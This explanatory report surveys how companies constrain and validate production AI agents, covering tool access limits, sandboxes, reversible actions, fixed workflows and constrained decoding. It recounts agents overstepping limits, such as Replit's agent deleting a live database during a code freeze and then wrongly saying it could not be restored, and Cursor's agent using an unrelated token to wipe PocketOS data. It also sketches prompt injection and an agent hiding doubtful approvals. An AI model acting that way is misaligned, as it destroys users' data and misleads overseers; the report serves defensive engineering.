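# Constraining and validating AI agents for production use

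## What a production agent does and how its mistakes cause losses

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A production agent does this in a company's live systems, where its actions affect real customers, records and money. Companies use these agents to answer customers, prepare insurance approvals, diagnose outages and change code. The agents make mistakes, and no training method has yet eliminated them.

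Companies therefore put limits and checks around the model. A *constraint* is a limit, set outside the model, on what an agent can do, regardless of what it decides. *Validation* means checking that an output, an action or a whole agent meets stated requirements, before or after it takes effect. Many of these measures, such as access rights, software tests and a second signature on a large payment, are older than language models. The mistakes that remain after constraints and checks are the *residual error*, and a company that deploys an agent has to decide how much of it to accept.

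### The agent loop

A chatbot takes a question and returns text, while an agent runs in a loop. A person or program gives the model an instruction and a description of each tool it may use. The model answers with either text or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function that, for example, issues a refund or deletes a file. The model cannot run the function itself, so ordinary software around it, the *harness*, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another call, or stops and reports.

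Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the loop with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. No programmer wrote that step in advance. Companies want agents for this flexibility, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will do.

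Many controls on agents depend on the short gap between the model's request and the moment the harness carries it out, when a program or a person can still refuse. Anthropic lists four places where oversight can be applied: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Care in one does not make up for carelessness in another, so a well-trained model with an overly permissive tool can still do damage.

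### Wrong sentences and wrong actions

In 2022 a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot how the airline's bereavement discount worked. The chatbot wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. The error cost Air Canada money only because Moffatt believed the answer and bought a ticket.

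An agent may act without such a reader in between. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates data tools, which look things up, from action tools, which update records or send messages. A mistaken call to an action tool takes effect as soon as the harness runs it. The agent also plans its next step from the result, so one misread order number can lead to a wrong refund, then a wrong email and a wrong entry in the customer's file.

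Some agent actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the calls.

Reversible mistakes also cost money when nobody notices them. Digital Today described a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production. The company could have cancelled each order, but nobody noticed the problem, and it ended up with hundreds of thousands of excess units.

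An agent's *blast radius* is the most damage it could do with the access it has. A chatbot that only answers questions has a small blast radius. A coding agent with an administrator's credentials may be able to delete the whole production database, and coding agents have done this.

### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a feature that lets a second model, instead of the user, approve the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous and draws on an internal log of real incidents.

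The first is overreach, in which the agent understands the user's goal and works towards it but goes further than the user authorised. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. The Business Times gives a more extreme example, in which an assistant has to book a class at midnight, finds the server down for maintenance, breaks into it and leaks other people's personal data. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like competent problem-solving.

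An agent can also honestly misjudge the consequences of its actions, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or another team's branch for its own. Anthropic defines this cause narrowly, as a misunderstanding of the blast radius, but plain factual errors belong with it. An agent that misreads a refund policy makes this kind of error without being hostile or overeager.

In a *prompt injection* attack, a third party plants text in a web page, file or message to try to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. For example, an email might tell an agent searching an inbox to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The usual error statistics are misleading for these attacks because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying until something works.

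The last cause is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. This is one developer's statement about its own products, and the evidence behind it is hard for outsiders to interpret. An agent that searches for spare credentials looks much the same whether it is overeager to finish its task or pursuing a goal of its own.

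Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. This is true at the moment of the tool call, since a deletion does the same damage whatever led to it. The argument is weaker for prevention. Clearer instructions reduce overreach and better information reduces misjudgment, but neither does much against a planted instruction, and a model with its own goal might behave well whenever it predicts that it will be checked.

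### One refund request, step by step

Suppose an online retailer's customer-service agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. It has tools to look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send a message. If it gets 99% of requests right, it still gets 100 a month wrong. Suja Viswesan, a vice-president at IBM, described a similar case in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to Digital Today.

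A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken, and attaches a photo. The request passes these points, and a check can sit at each of them:

1. **Before the request arrives.** The retailer tests the agent on old requests whose right answers it knows. It also decides what the agent's account can do. An account that can pay only to the original card, and never more than the order's price, rules out many mistakes in advance.
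2. **The message comes in.** Software can scan the text and the photo for instructions aimed at the agent.
3. **The agent looks up the order.** A fixed workflow can make this step compulsory, so that no refund ever precedes a lookup. Access rights can restrict the lookup to this customer's orders.
4. **The order record comes back.** It may contain text that outsiders wrote, such as a delivery note, so this is a second place to look for planted instructions.
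5. **The agent requests a $60 refund.** No money has moved. A program can confirm that the order exists, that it falls within the return period and that nobody has refunded it already. A second model can read the case and judge whether a refund fits. A person can approve or refuse.
6. **The agent writes to the customer.** A check can compare the promise in the message with the payment.
7. **After the case closes.** Staff can review a sample of cases, and an alarm can go off when the day's refunds rise above their usual total. If the refund was wrong, someone can try to recover it.

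At the refund desk, an overreaching agent adds a $20 voucher that nobody authorised. An agent making an honest mistake refunds all six lamps in the order when only one was broken. In the third case, text hidden in the photo instructs the agent to approve the claim. The fourth cause of harm is harder to picture at a refund desk, but a close example is an agent that approves doubtful claims to keep its satisfaction score high and hides that it is doing so.

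The limit on the agent's account is a constraint because it holds even if the model is entirely wrong about the case. The tests before release are validation. The scan of the message, the rules on the refund and the check on the reply are *guardrails*, checks that run while the agent works and can block or change an input, output or action, or *escalate* it, which means handing the decision to a person. Vendors often use the word guardrail far more loosely, so a buyer learns very little from hearing that a product "has guardrails". OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists the model, its tools and guardrails as an agent's three elements, and counts anything that keeps decisions in line with human intent, policy and ethics as a guardrail.

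Techniques also fall into three grades of maturity. Some are *on by default in widely used products*. Claude Code, for instance, asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file unless the user changes the setting. Others are *available as an option in commercial products*, as second-model approval in Claude Code was at its launch. The rest are *research prototypes*, which exist in papers and experimental code. The grades describe availability rather than strength, so a default that users click through may catch less than an option that few have switched on.

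### What companies had deployed by late 2025

Companies rarely publish how their agents work, so Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked the engineers for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilot use. They also ran an online survey, which drew 306 responses, and based their main results on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

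Of 60 respondents, 68% said their production agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said at most four. Agents still in research or prototype stages ran longer. A step limit stops an error from compounding over a long run, but it doesn't prevent a bad action at the first step.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which engineers set the sequence of tasks and the model works within each task. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it ran the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent can access. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent that diagnoses outages, for example, writes a bug report and leaves the repair to an engineer. About half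 of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who are available to notice errors and less likely to sue over them.

Pan and colleagues asked 31 survey respondents to tick every method they used to evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used written rules. The answers do not show which method each respondent relied on most, although the paper's summary says that 74% of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The interviews support that claim somewhat better, since every team that used a model as a judge also had people review its verdicts. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Coding teams can check their agents more easily because code either passes its tests or fails them. The insurance team may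 learn of a mistake only when a payment goes missing or a patient's approval comes late.

Reliability was the top challenge, though the sample was small. When 29 respondents ranked five areas by importance, 11 of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes speed, scale and computing resources. Governance came first for 3%. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey of more than 1,300 professionals by LangChain, which sells agent-building software, 32% also named quality as a top barrier. The interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* show that teams got unreliable agents into production by giving up some capability for control, using short runs, fixed sequences, narrow access and a person at the end of the process.

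The sample favours successful agents and people close to the researchers. The researchers began with teams in their professional network, and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and only companies whose policies allowed an interview took part. A team that had abandoned its agent would not appear among the 86. Pan and colleagues present the figures as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The figures also date from 2025. The teams that named their models mentioned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer generations have since overtaken all three.

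### More access in 2026

The clearest change since then is that more teams let their agents write data. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by an investment firm with the software companies Notion and Vercel, found that the share rose from 52% to 89% of teams using agents in a year. In the later survey, according to Notion (2026), 65% allowed writing with a human in the loop, 25% granted full autonomy, and 10% kept their agents read-only. Human approval and restricted permissions were the most common controls. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, cautions that the 1,048 respondents do not represent the industry and that each year's survey reached different people. Even so, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 37-point rise.

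From usage data, Anthropic estimated that 80% of sampled tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% from agents with some human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed near 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

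Managers at large companies describe looser oversight. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In the survey, 59% said that conversational AI and virtual agents could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. These answers reflect what managers believe about their own teams, which may differ from what the software does.

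Figures on the resulting harm come mostly from vendors. Sinch, a customer-communications firm, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 leaders in its field, and 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. A rollback shows that a company found a fault after release, but not how much the fault cost. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, had Harris Poll question 685 chief information officers in eight countries in July 2026. *„AI-Agent sprawl”*, from the Polish business site Wprost, reported that 31% said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers. In Britain the share was 53%, and only 49% of companies there could reconstruct what the agent had done.

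## Limiting what an agent can reach and making its actions reversible

The expected harm from an agent depends on how often it breaks a rule and how much damage follows when it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, express this as a score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

P is the share of tasks in which the agent violates a constraint, and E is the average severity of those violations on a scale from 0 to 1. Better models and clearer instructions mostly lower P, while access limits and reversible actions mostly lower E and still work when the model is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

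If the refund agent's 100 mistakes a month all resemble the $60 lamp, they cost at most $6,000. A single misplaced decimal point that turns a $60 refund into $6,000 costs as much again. An account that cannot pay out more than the order's price would block the $6,000 refund, but not the mistaken $60 ones.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is an old rule of computer security that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it the first principle for autonomous agents and advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

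*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. At the refund desk, the agent would have no tool for changing prices and could not issue a refund before looking up the order. It could refund only the card on that order and see only the card's last four digits. A sub-agent that translates messages would have no authority to make payments.

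Few systems come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Unused permissions may do no harm for years in a script that repeats the same steps, but an agent chooses its own steps and may use them.

Models do not reliably choose a narrow tool when one is enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Every tool could complete the task, so an agent never needed a broad one. Six of the models still used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

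The researchers also made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. Newer models may do better, but production systems have connection errors every day, and a limit enforced outside the model still holds when they occur.

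### Limits on data, credentials and money

The simplest limit is read-only access, which the database enforces by rejecting any write from the agent's account. A stricter version gives the agent a *read replica*, a continuously updated copy of the database, so that the agent's commands never reach the original. The refund agent needs to read orders and the refund policy but not edit them.

A *wrapper interface* is a small program that sits between the agent and a production system and offers only a few operations. Its code enforces that limit as long as the agent has no credentials to bypass it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed used wrappers to hide the details of its production systems from an agent that diagnoses outages. A retailer could offer the agent a refund function that accepts an order number and an item but no amount. The wrapper would take the price and the card from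 the order record, so the agent could not misplace a decimal point in the refund amount.

Another interviewed team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. The company's access-control system checks each request as if the user had made it, so employees cannot use the agent to read files they could not open themselves. This offers much less protection when the user is an administrator, because the agent inherits all of the administrator's permissions.

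Agents usually prove their permissions to a service with a *token*, a string of characters. The service that issued the token enforces its scope and expiry date. If an agent misplaces a token that covers one customer's case and expires after ten minutes, or someone steals it, whoever has it can do little with it. A permanent token for the whole company account gives any program that finds it the same access as the token's owner.

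To enforce a spending cap, the payment service or the wrapper, rather than the model, keeps a running total and blocks further payments once it reaches the limit. The retailer's 10,000 requests a month at $60 each come to about $20,000 a day, so a daily cap of $25,000 would stop an agent that began paying every claim twice. It would not prevent the 100 ordinary mistakes a month, because any cap has to be set above normal spending.

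### Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

Agents that run code need limits on the computer itself. In a process sandbox, the operating system gives the agent's programs a restricted view of the machine, with their own set of files, processes and network connections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. IronClaw, one of the agent systems it examines, sandboxes tools that it calls directly, but not tools that it calls through a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

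A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. The *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, enforces the boundary from outside. An agent that gains full administrator rights inside the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the real computer.

Neither boundary controls what the agent sends over a permitted connection. A firewall or *proxy*, a program that relays network traffic, does this by checking each outgoing request against a list of approved destinations. The refund agent needs to contact only the retailer's order, payment and messaging systems.

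Cloud coding agents combine these measures. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and a limit on computing resources.

### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes in unusual detail how three products isolate models from the same family in different ways. The independent developer Willison (2026) welcomed the account because makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which leaves users unsure how far to trust the sandboxes.

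| | claude.ai (running code) | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Software developers | Office workers |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Isolation | Container that lasts one session | Operating-system sandbox | Full virtual machine |
| Files within reach | The session's temporary files | Reads allowed, writes only in the workspace | Folders the user selects |
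| What the user must judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Which folders to share |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Very low | Starting a whole machine |

When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a container built with gVisor, software that sits between a program and the server's operating system. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the container's main purpose is to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another. This design limits Claude's usefulness as well as the damage it can do, because Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's files.

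Claude Code needs those files, along with the command line and the network. Anthropic first had it ask the user to approve every write, command and network connection, reasoning that developers can read the commands. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's own tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It allows writes inside the workspace and blocks the network by default. The agent can work inside these limits without asking, so permission requests fell by 84%.

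Cowork does similar work for people who may not be able to read a shell command, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not depend on their judgment: a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's main credentials stay outside the machine, which receives a limited token for each session that Anthropic can revoke separately. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete.

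Anthropic later loosened this design. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. The company moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the MCP servers that users install on their own computers, partly because some must communicate with other local programs. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

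Anthropic also reported several security failures, generally in components it had added itself rather than in established ones. In some cases, data left through a connection that the rules permitted. The company now treats approving a destination as granting the agent access to every function it can reach there. Isolation also prevented business customers' security software from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine.

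### Making actions reversible

A company can also allow an action and keep the means to undo it. There are several established ways:

- **Drafts.** The agent writes a message or payment into a queue, and nothing leaves until a person or another program releases it.
- **Staging copies.** The agent works on a copy of the system, and someone later transfers the approved changes to the real one.
- **Version control.** The system keeps every earlier version of a file, so a bad edit does not destroy a good one.
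- **Delayed execution.** The system accepts a deletion at once but carries it out hours or days later.
- **Separate backups.** Copies sit in another account, for which the agent has no credentials.

Copying a database used to be slow and expensive. Neon, a database company, uses *copy-on-write*, in which a new copy shares the original's stored data and saves only later changes. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history, so an app builder such as Replit can restore a database to any moment in that period.

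Railway, a cloud-hosting company, holds its agent's changes in a draft that the user can review. In May 2026, a user called danniel-porto complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had erased a database that had no backup. An automated reply pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so the deletion had never happened.

An undo button does not guarantee that an action can be fully reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper sorts agent actions into five classes, shown here with examples from the refund desk.

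| Class | Meaning | Refund-desk example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Changing a private label on a case | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known cost | Ordering a replacement lamp that the warehouse can cancel for a fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Locking a customer's account | Ask every time |
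| R4 | Irreversible | Sending the customer a message | Never act alone |

The last row shows why reversibility cannot be the only criterion. Most customer-service messages do no harm, and an agent that needs approval for every one saves very little work. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use their classes to supplement judgments about severity.

They applied the classes to 536 real tools and labelled 62% as having no outside effect. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts. One of the two authors rated 148 of the tools again with the help of AI suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic.

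Their experiments also showed that restoring a backup can erase other people's work. An agent edited a file, a person then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's mistake and the person's work. Merging the changes paragraph by paragraph kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, the program had to leave the decision to a person. In a test with Git, the standard version-control program, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's change in place.

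Actions outside the company are even harder to reverse. A common approach, the *saga pattern*, pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule authorising an action should authorise its compensation at the same time. It concedes that nobody can unsend an email, and that compensation becomes difficult when several agents change the same system at once.

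Refunds become harder to undo as they progress. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. The retailer could therefore record each refund as pending and release the day's payments at midnight. It can cancel a wrong refund at no cost until then, but afterwards it has to ask the customer for the money back. It should also hold the message to the customer until the payment goes out, because Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot promised. Honest customers would wait up to a day longer for their refunds.

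### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent before the agent deleted the app's live database. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent had direct access to that data because the app used one database for both development and live use. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, wrote afterwards that it had never imagined this. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period without any changes, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time, so the freeze was only text given to the model.

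The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is generated text, like the rest of its output, so a company needs recovery instructions from a more reliable source.

Either a separate development database or read-only access to the production one would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent can only plan. By December 2026, according to Replit, the agent could not modify the production database and could read it only through a replica. Users can recover a deleted database for seven days. Replit says they can also return the whole app to an earlier checkpoint with one click.

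The agent can still affect live data in one way. When a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development database. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the new name, the column's data is lost. Asking the user to approve a deletion is safer than letting the agent make it alone, as long as the user reads the request.

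### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which was hosted on Railway (Hackread, *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*).

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the agent, while working in the staging environment, found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. A single request deleted the volume and the backups that Railway stored with it.

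Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The rule, as the agent later quoted it, covered only destructive *Git* commands. Deleting a storage volume plainly violates the rule's spirit, but the wording shows how easily a written instruction can fail to cover the case that matters.

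Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment. He admitted that the process for creating a token did not make this choice clear. The limits he lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do, so a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete its database. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation addresses this gap.

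Other limits would have been more reliable. A sandbox that hid files unrelated to the task would have kept the agent from finding the token. A network rule blocking Railway would have stopped the request, although a team that uses its agent to manage Railway would probably have approved that destination. A delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately.

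Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups. It also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane learned of the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion, which was too late to prevent disruption for customers. By then PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and rental companies had been unable to find bookings for customers who arrived on the Saturday.

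### Where access limits fall short

Permissions are often too coarse for the task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested finer ones on 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Limiting permissions by department reduced the agent's exposure, measured as the sum of its permissions weighted by risk, by 27.9%. Using a small model to read each task and predict which permissions the task needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

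The small model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, more than double the 10% that Noyan had set in advance as the most a company could accept. At the refund desk, that rate would leave about 2,100 requests a month waiting for a person or failing. The 84.4% includes the wrongly withheld permissions, so it overstates the benefit. An attacker who can alter the task description can also cause the model to grant too many permissions.

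Access limits also don't prevent mistakes within the permitted range. For example, an agent may refund the correct price to the correct card for a lamp that was never broken. Catching that mistake requires checking the content of the request, such as with a written rule or a second reader.

Reading data can cause harm if the agent can also send data out. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A policy requiring approval only before writes would have stopped 18. A policy that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have stopped all 29, while adding only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stopping the 11 additional attacks depends on counting an ordinary page visit as a possible leak.

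Tight limits make an agent less useful and harder to maintain. An agent that can only read cannot issue a refund, which may be why only a tenth of teams in the 2026 Amplify Partners survey still kept their agents read-only. Someone has to update permissions whenever tools or tasks change, and a busy team may find it easier to grant broad access once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

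It is better not to use an agent for some work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value.

### Maturity

Database permissions, limited tokens, virtual machines and backups are basic tools that are mature and predate AI agents, and commercial products offer all of them. Some widely used products turn on protections by default, such as claude.ai's containers, Cowork's virtual machine and Replit's separate databases. A company has to choose and configure most other protections, as PocketOS's token shows.

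*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented sandboxes or virtual machines for 9 of 30 agents, mostly coding and browser agents. Of 13 agents for businesses, 7 had documented guardrail options but no documented containment. Some vendors may isolate their agents without documenting it, but customers cannot rely on that.

Permissions that adjust to each task and general-purpose undo are both still research prototypes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, a prototype that restores a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving only what changed. This works for files inside the sandbox. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

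## Fixing the sequence of steps and the format of outputs

An agent with narrow access can still pay a refund before looking up the order, or pay the same refund twice. A company can prevent many such mistakes by leaving fewer decisions to the model. Engineers can set the sequence of steps in code, restrict the format of the model's outputs, and check the values in them before the system pays any money.

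### Who chooses the next step

In the least constrained design, the model plans how to handle the whole case. The retailer gives it the four tools and a prompt containing the refund policy, including an instruction such as "always look up the order before issuing a refund". The model will usually follow this instruction in the broken lamp case. But if a customer's message already contains the order number, the price and the delivery date, the model may skip the lookup and issue the refund.

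In a *fixed workflow*, the approach of most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, code sets the sequence instead:

1. The model reads the message and extracts the order number, the item and the complaint.
2. Code looks up the order and confirms that it is recent enough and that nobody has refunded the item.
3. The model compares the complaint and the photo with the refund policy and answers "covered", "not covered" or "unsure".
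4. If the answer is "covered", code refunds the recorded price. If it is "unsure", code sends the case to a person.
5. The model writes the reply.

This version cannot skip the lookup or pay before the checks. It also cannot add an unauthorised $20 voucher, because no step issues vouchers. The model can still misread the photo in step 3, or promise a voucher in step 5 that the retailer has to honour.

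### Salesforce's move towards scripts

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, used to let the model decide the whole sequence of steps. According to Salesforce, the model could follow different steps each time it handled the same request, so an agent that passed its tests could behave differently in production. Agents lost track of completed steps and made users repeat them. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model, which made it slow and expensive.

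Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a language for writing agents, in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025). It combines logic instructions, which run as ordinary code without the model, with prompt instructions, which the model interprets. The new version of Agentforce built around Agent Script became generally available in February 2026. Salesforce now advises developers to write a decision as code whenever code can express it, and to reserve the model for language and judgment.

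Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer. Code collects both accounts and the amount, compares the amount with the transfer limit and fetches the balance. It sets a variable, `validation_passed`, to true only when every check has passed. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer tool off the model's list of tools, so no wording from the customer can get the model to call it. The account numbers and the amount come from stored variables, so the model does not retype them.

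The retailer could likewise reveal its refund tool only after step 2. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks a tool, because the model would then decide when to unlock it.

Scripts can have bugs too. In Agentforce, one block of code runs before the model each time the agent processes something, including after every tool call, so code there that issues a refund could issue it several times in one conversation. A tool also stays available after use unless the developer disables it, so the model may call it again. Bugs like these are repeatable, which makes them easier to find by testing than the model's occasional mistakes. Salesforce supports the redesign with examples but not error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

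### How constrained decoding works

In a fixed workflow, code has to read what the model writes. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 but may receive the word "two". *Constrained decoding* prevents this by making it impossible for the model to write an answer in the wrong format.

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token it knows, and the software then picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the process:

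1. The developer writes a *schema*, a description of the fields an answer must have and the type of value in each. A minimal refund schema has one field, `amount`, which must hold a number.
2. Software converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that determines which strings of text are valid.
3. Before each new token, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next. An opening brace is legal at the start of the answer, for example, but not halfway through the word "amount".
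4. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 100%.
5. The software picks a token, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the answer is complete.

Suppose the refund agent has written `{"amount":` and the correct refund is $60. With invented probabilities, the next pick might look like this:

| Next token | Before | Legal? | After |
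|---|---|---|---|
| `60` | 72% | Yes | 96% |
| `600` | 3% | Yes | 4% |
| `"` (which would start a piece of text) | 15% | No | 0% |
| `$` | 10% | No | 0% |

The probabilities of the legal tokens add up to 75%, so the software divides each of them by 0.75. In general, if p is a token's original probability and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all legal tokens, the new probability is p/Z for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one.

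The constraint guarantees that the answer contains a number and makes the right number more likely. But it also raises the chance of a $600 refund from 3% to 4%. A quarter of the answers would otherwise have been malformed, and the payment system would probably have rejected them. Some of those visible failures are now valid requests for the wrong amount.

A tighter schema can remove that error too. After looking up the order, code can write a schema for that request that permits only the prices in the order. If the lamp is the only item, the schema permits only `60`, which rules out `600`.

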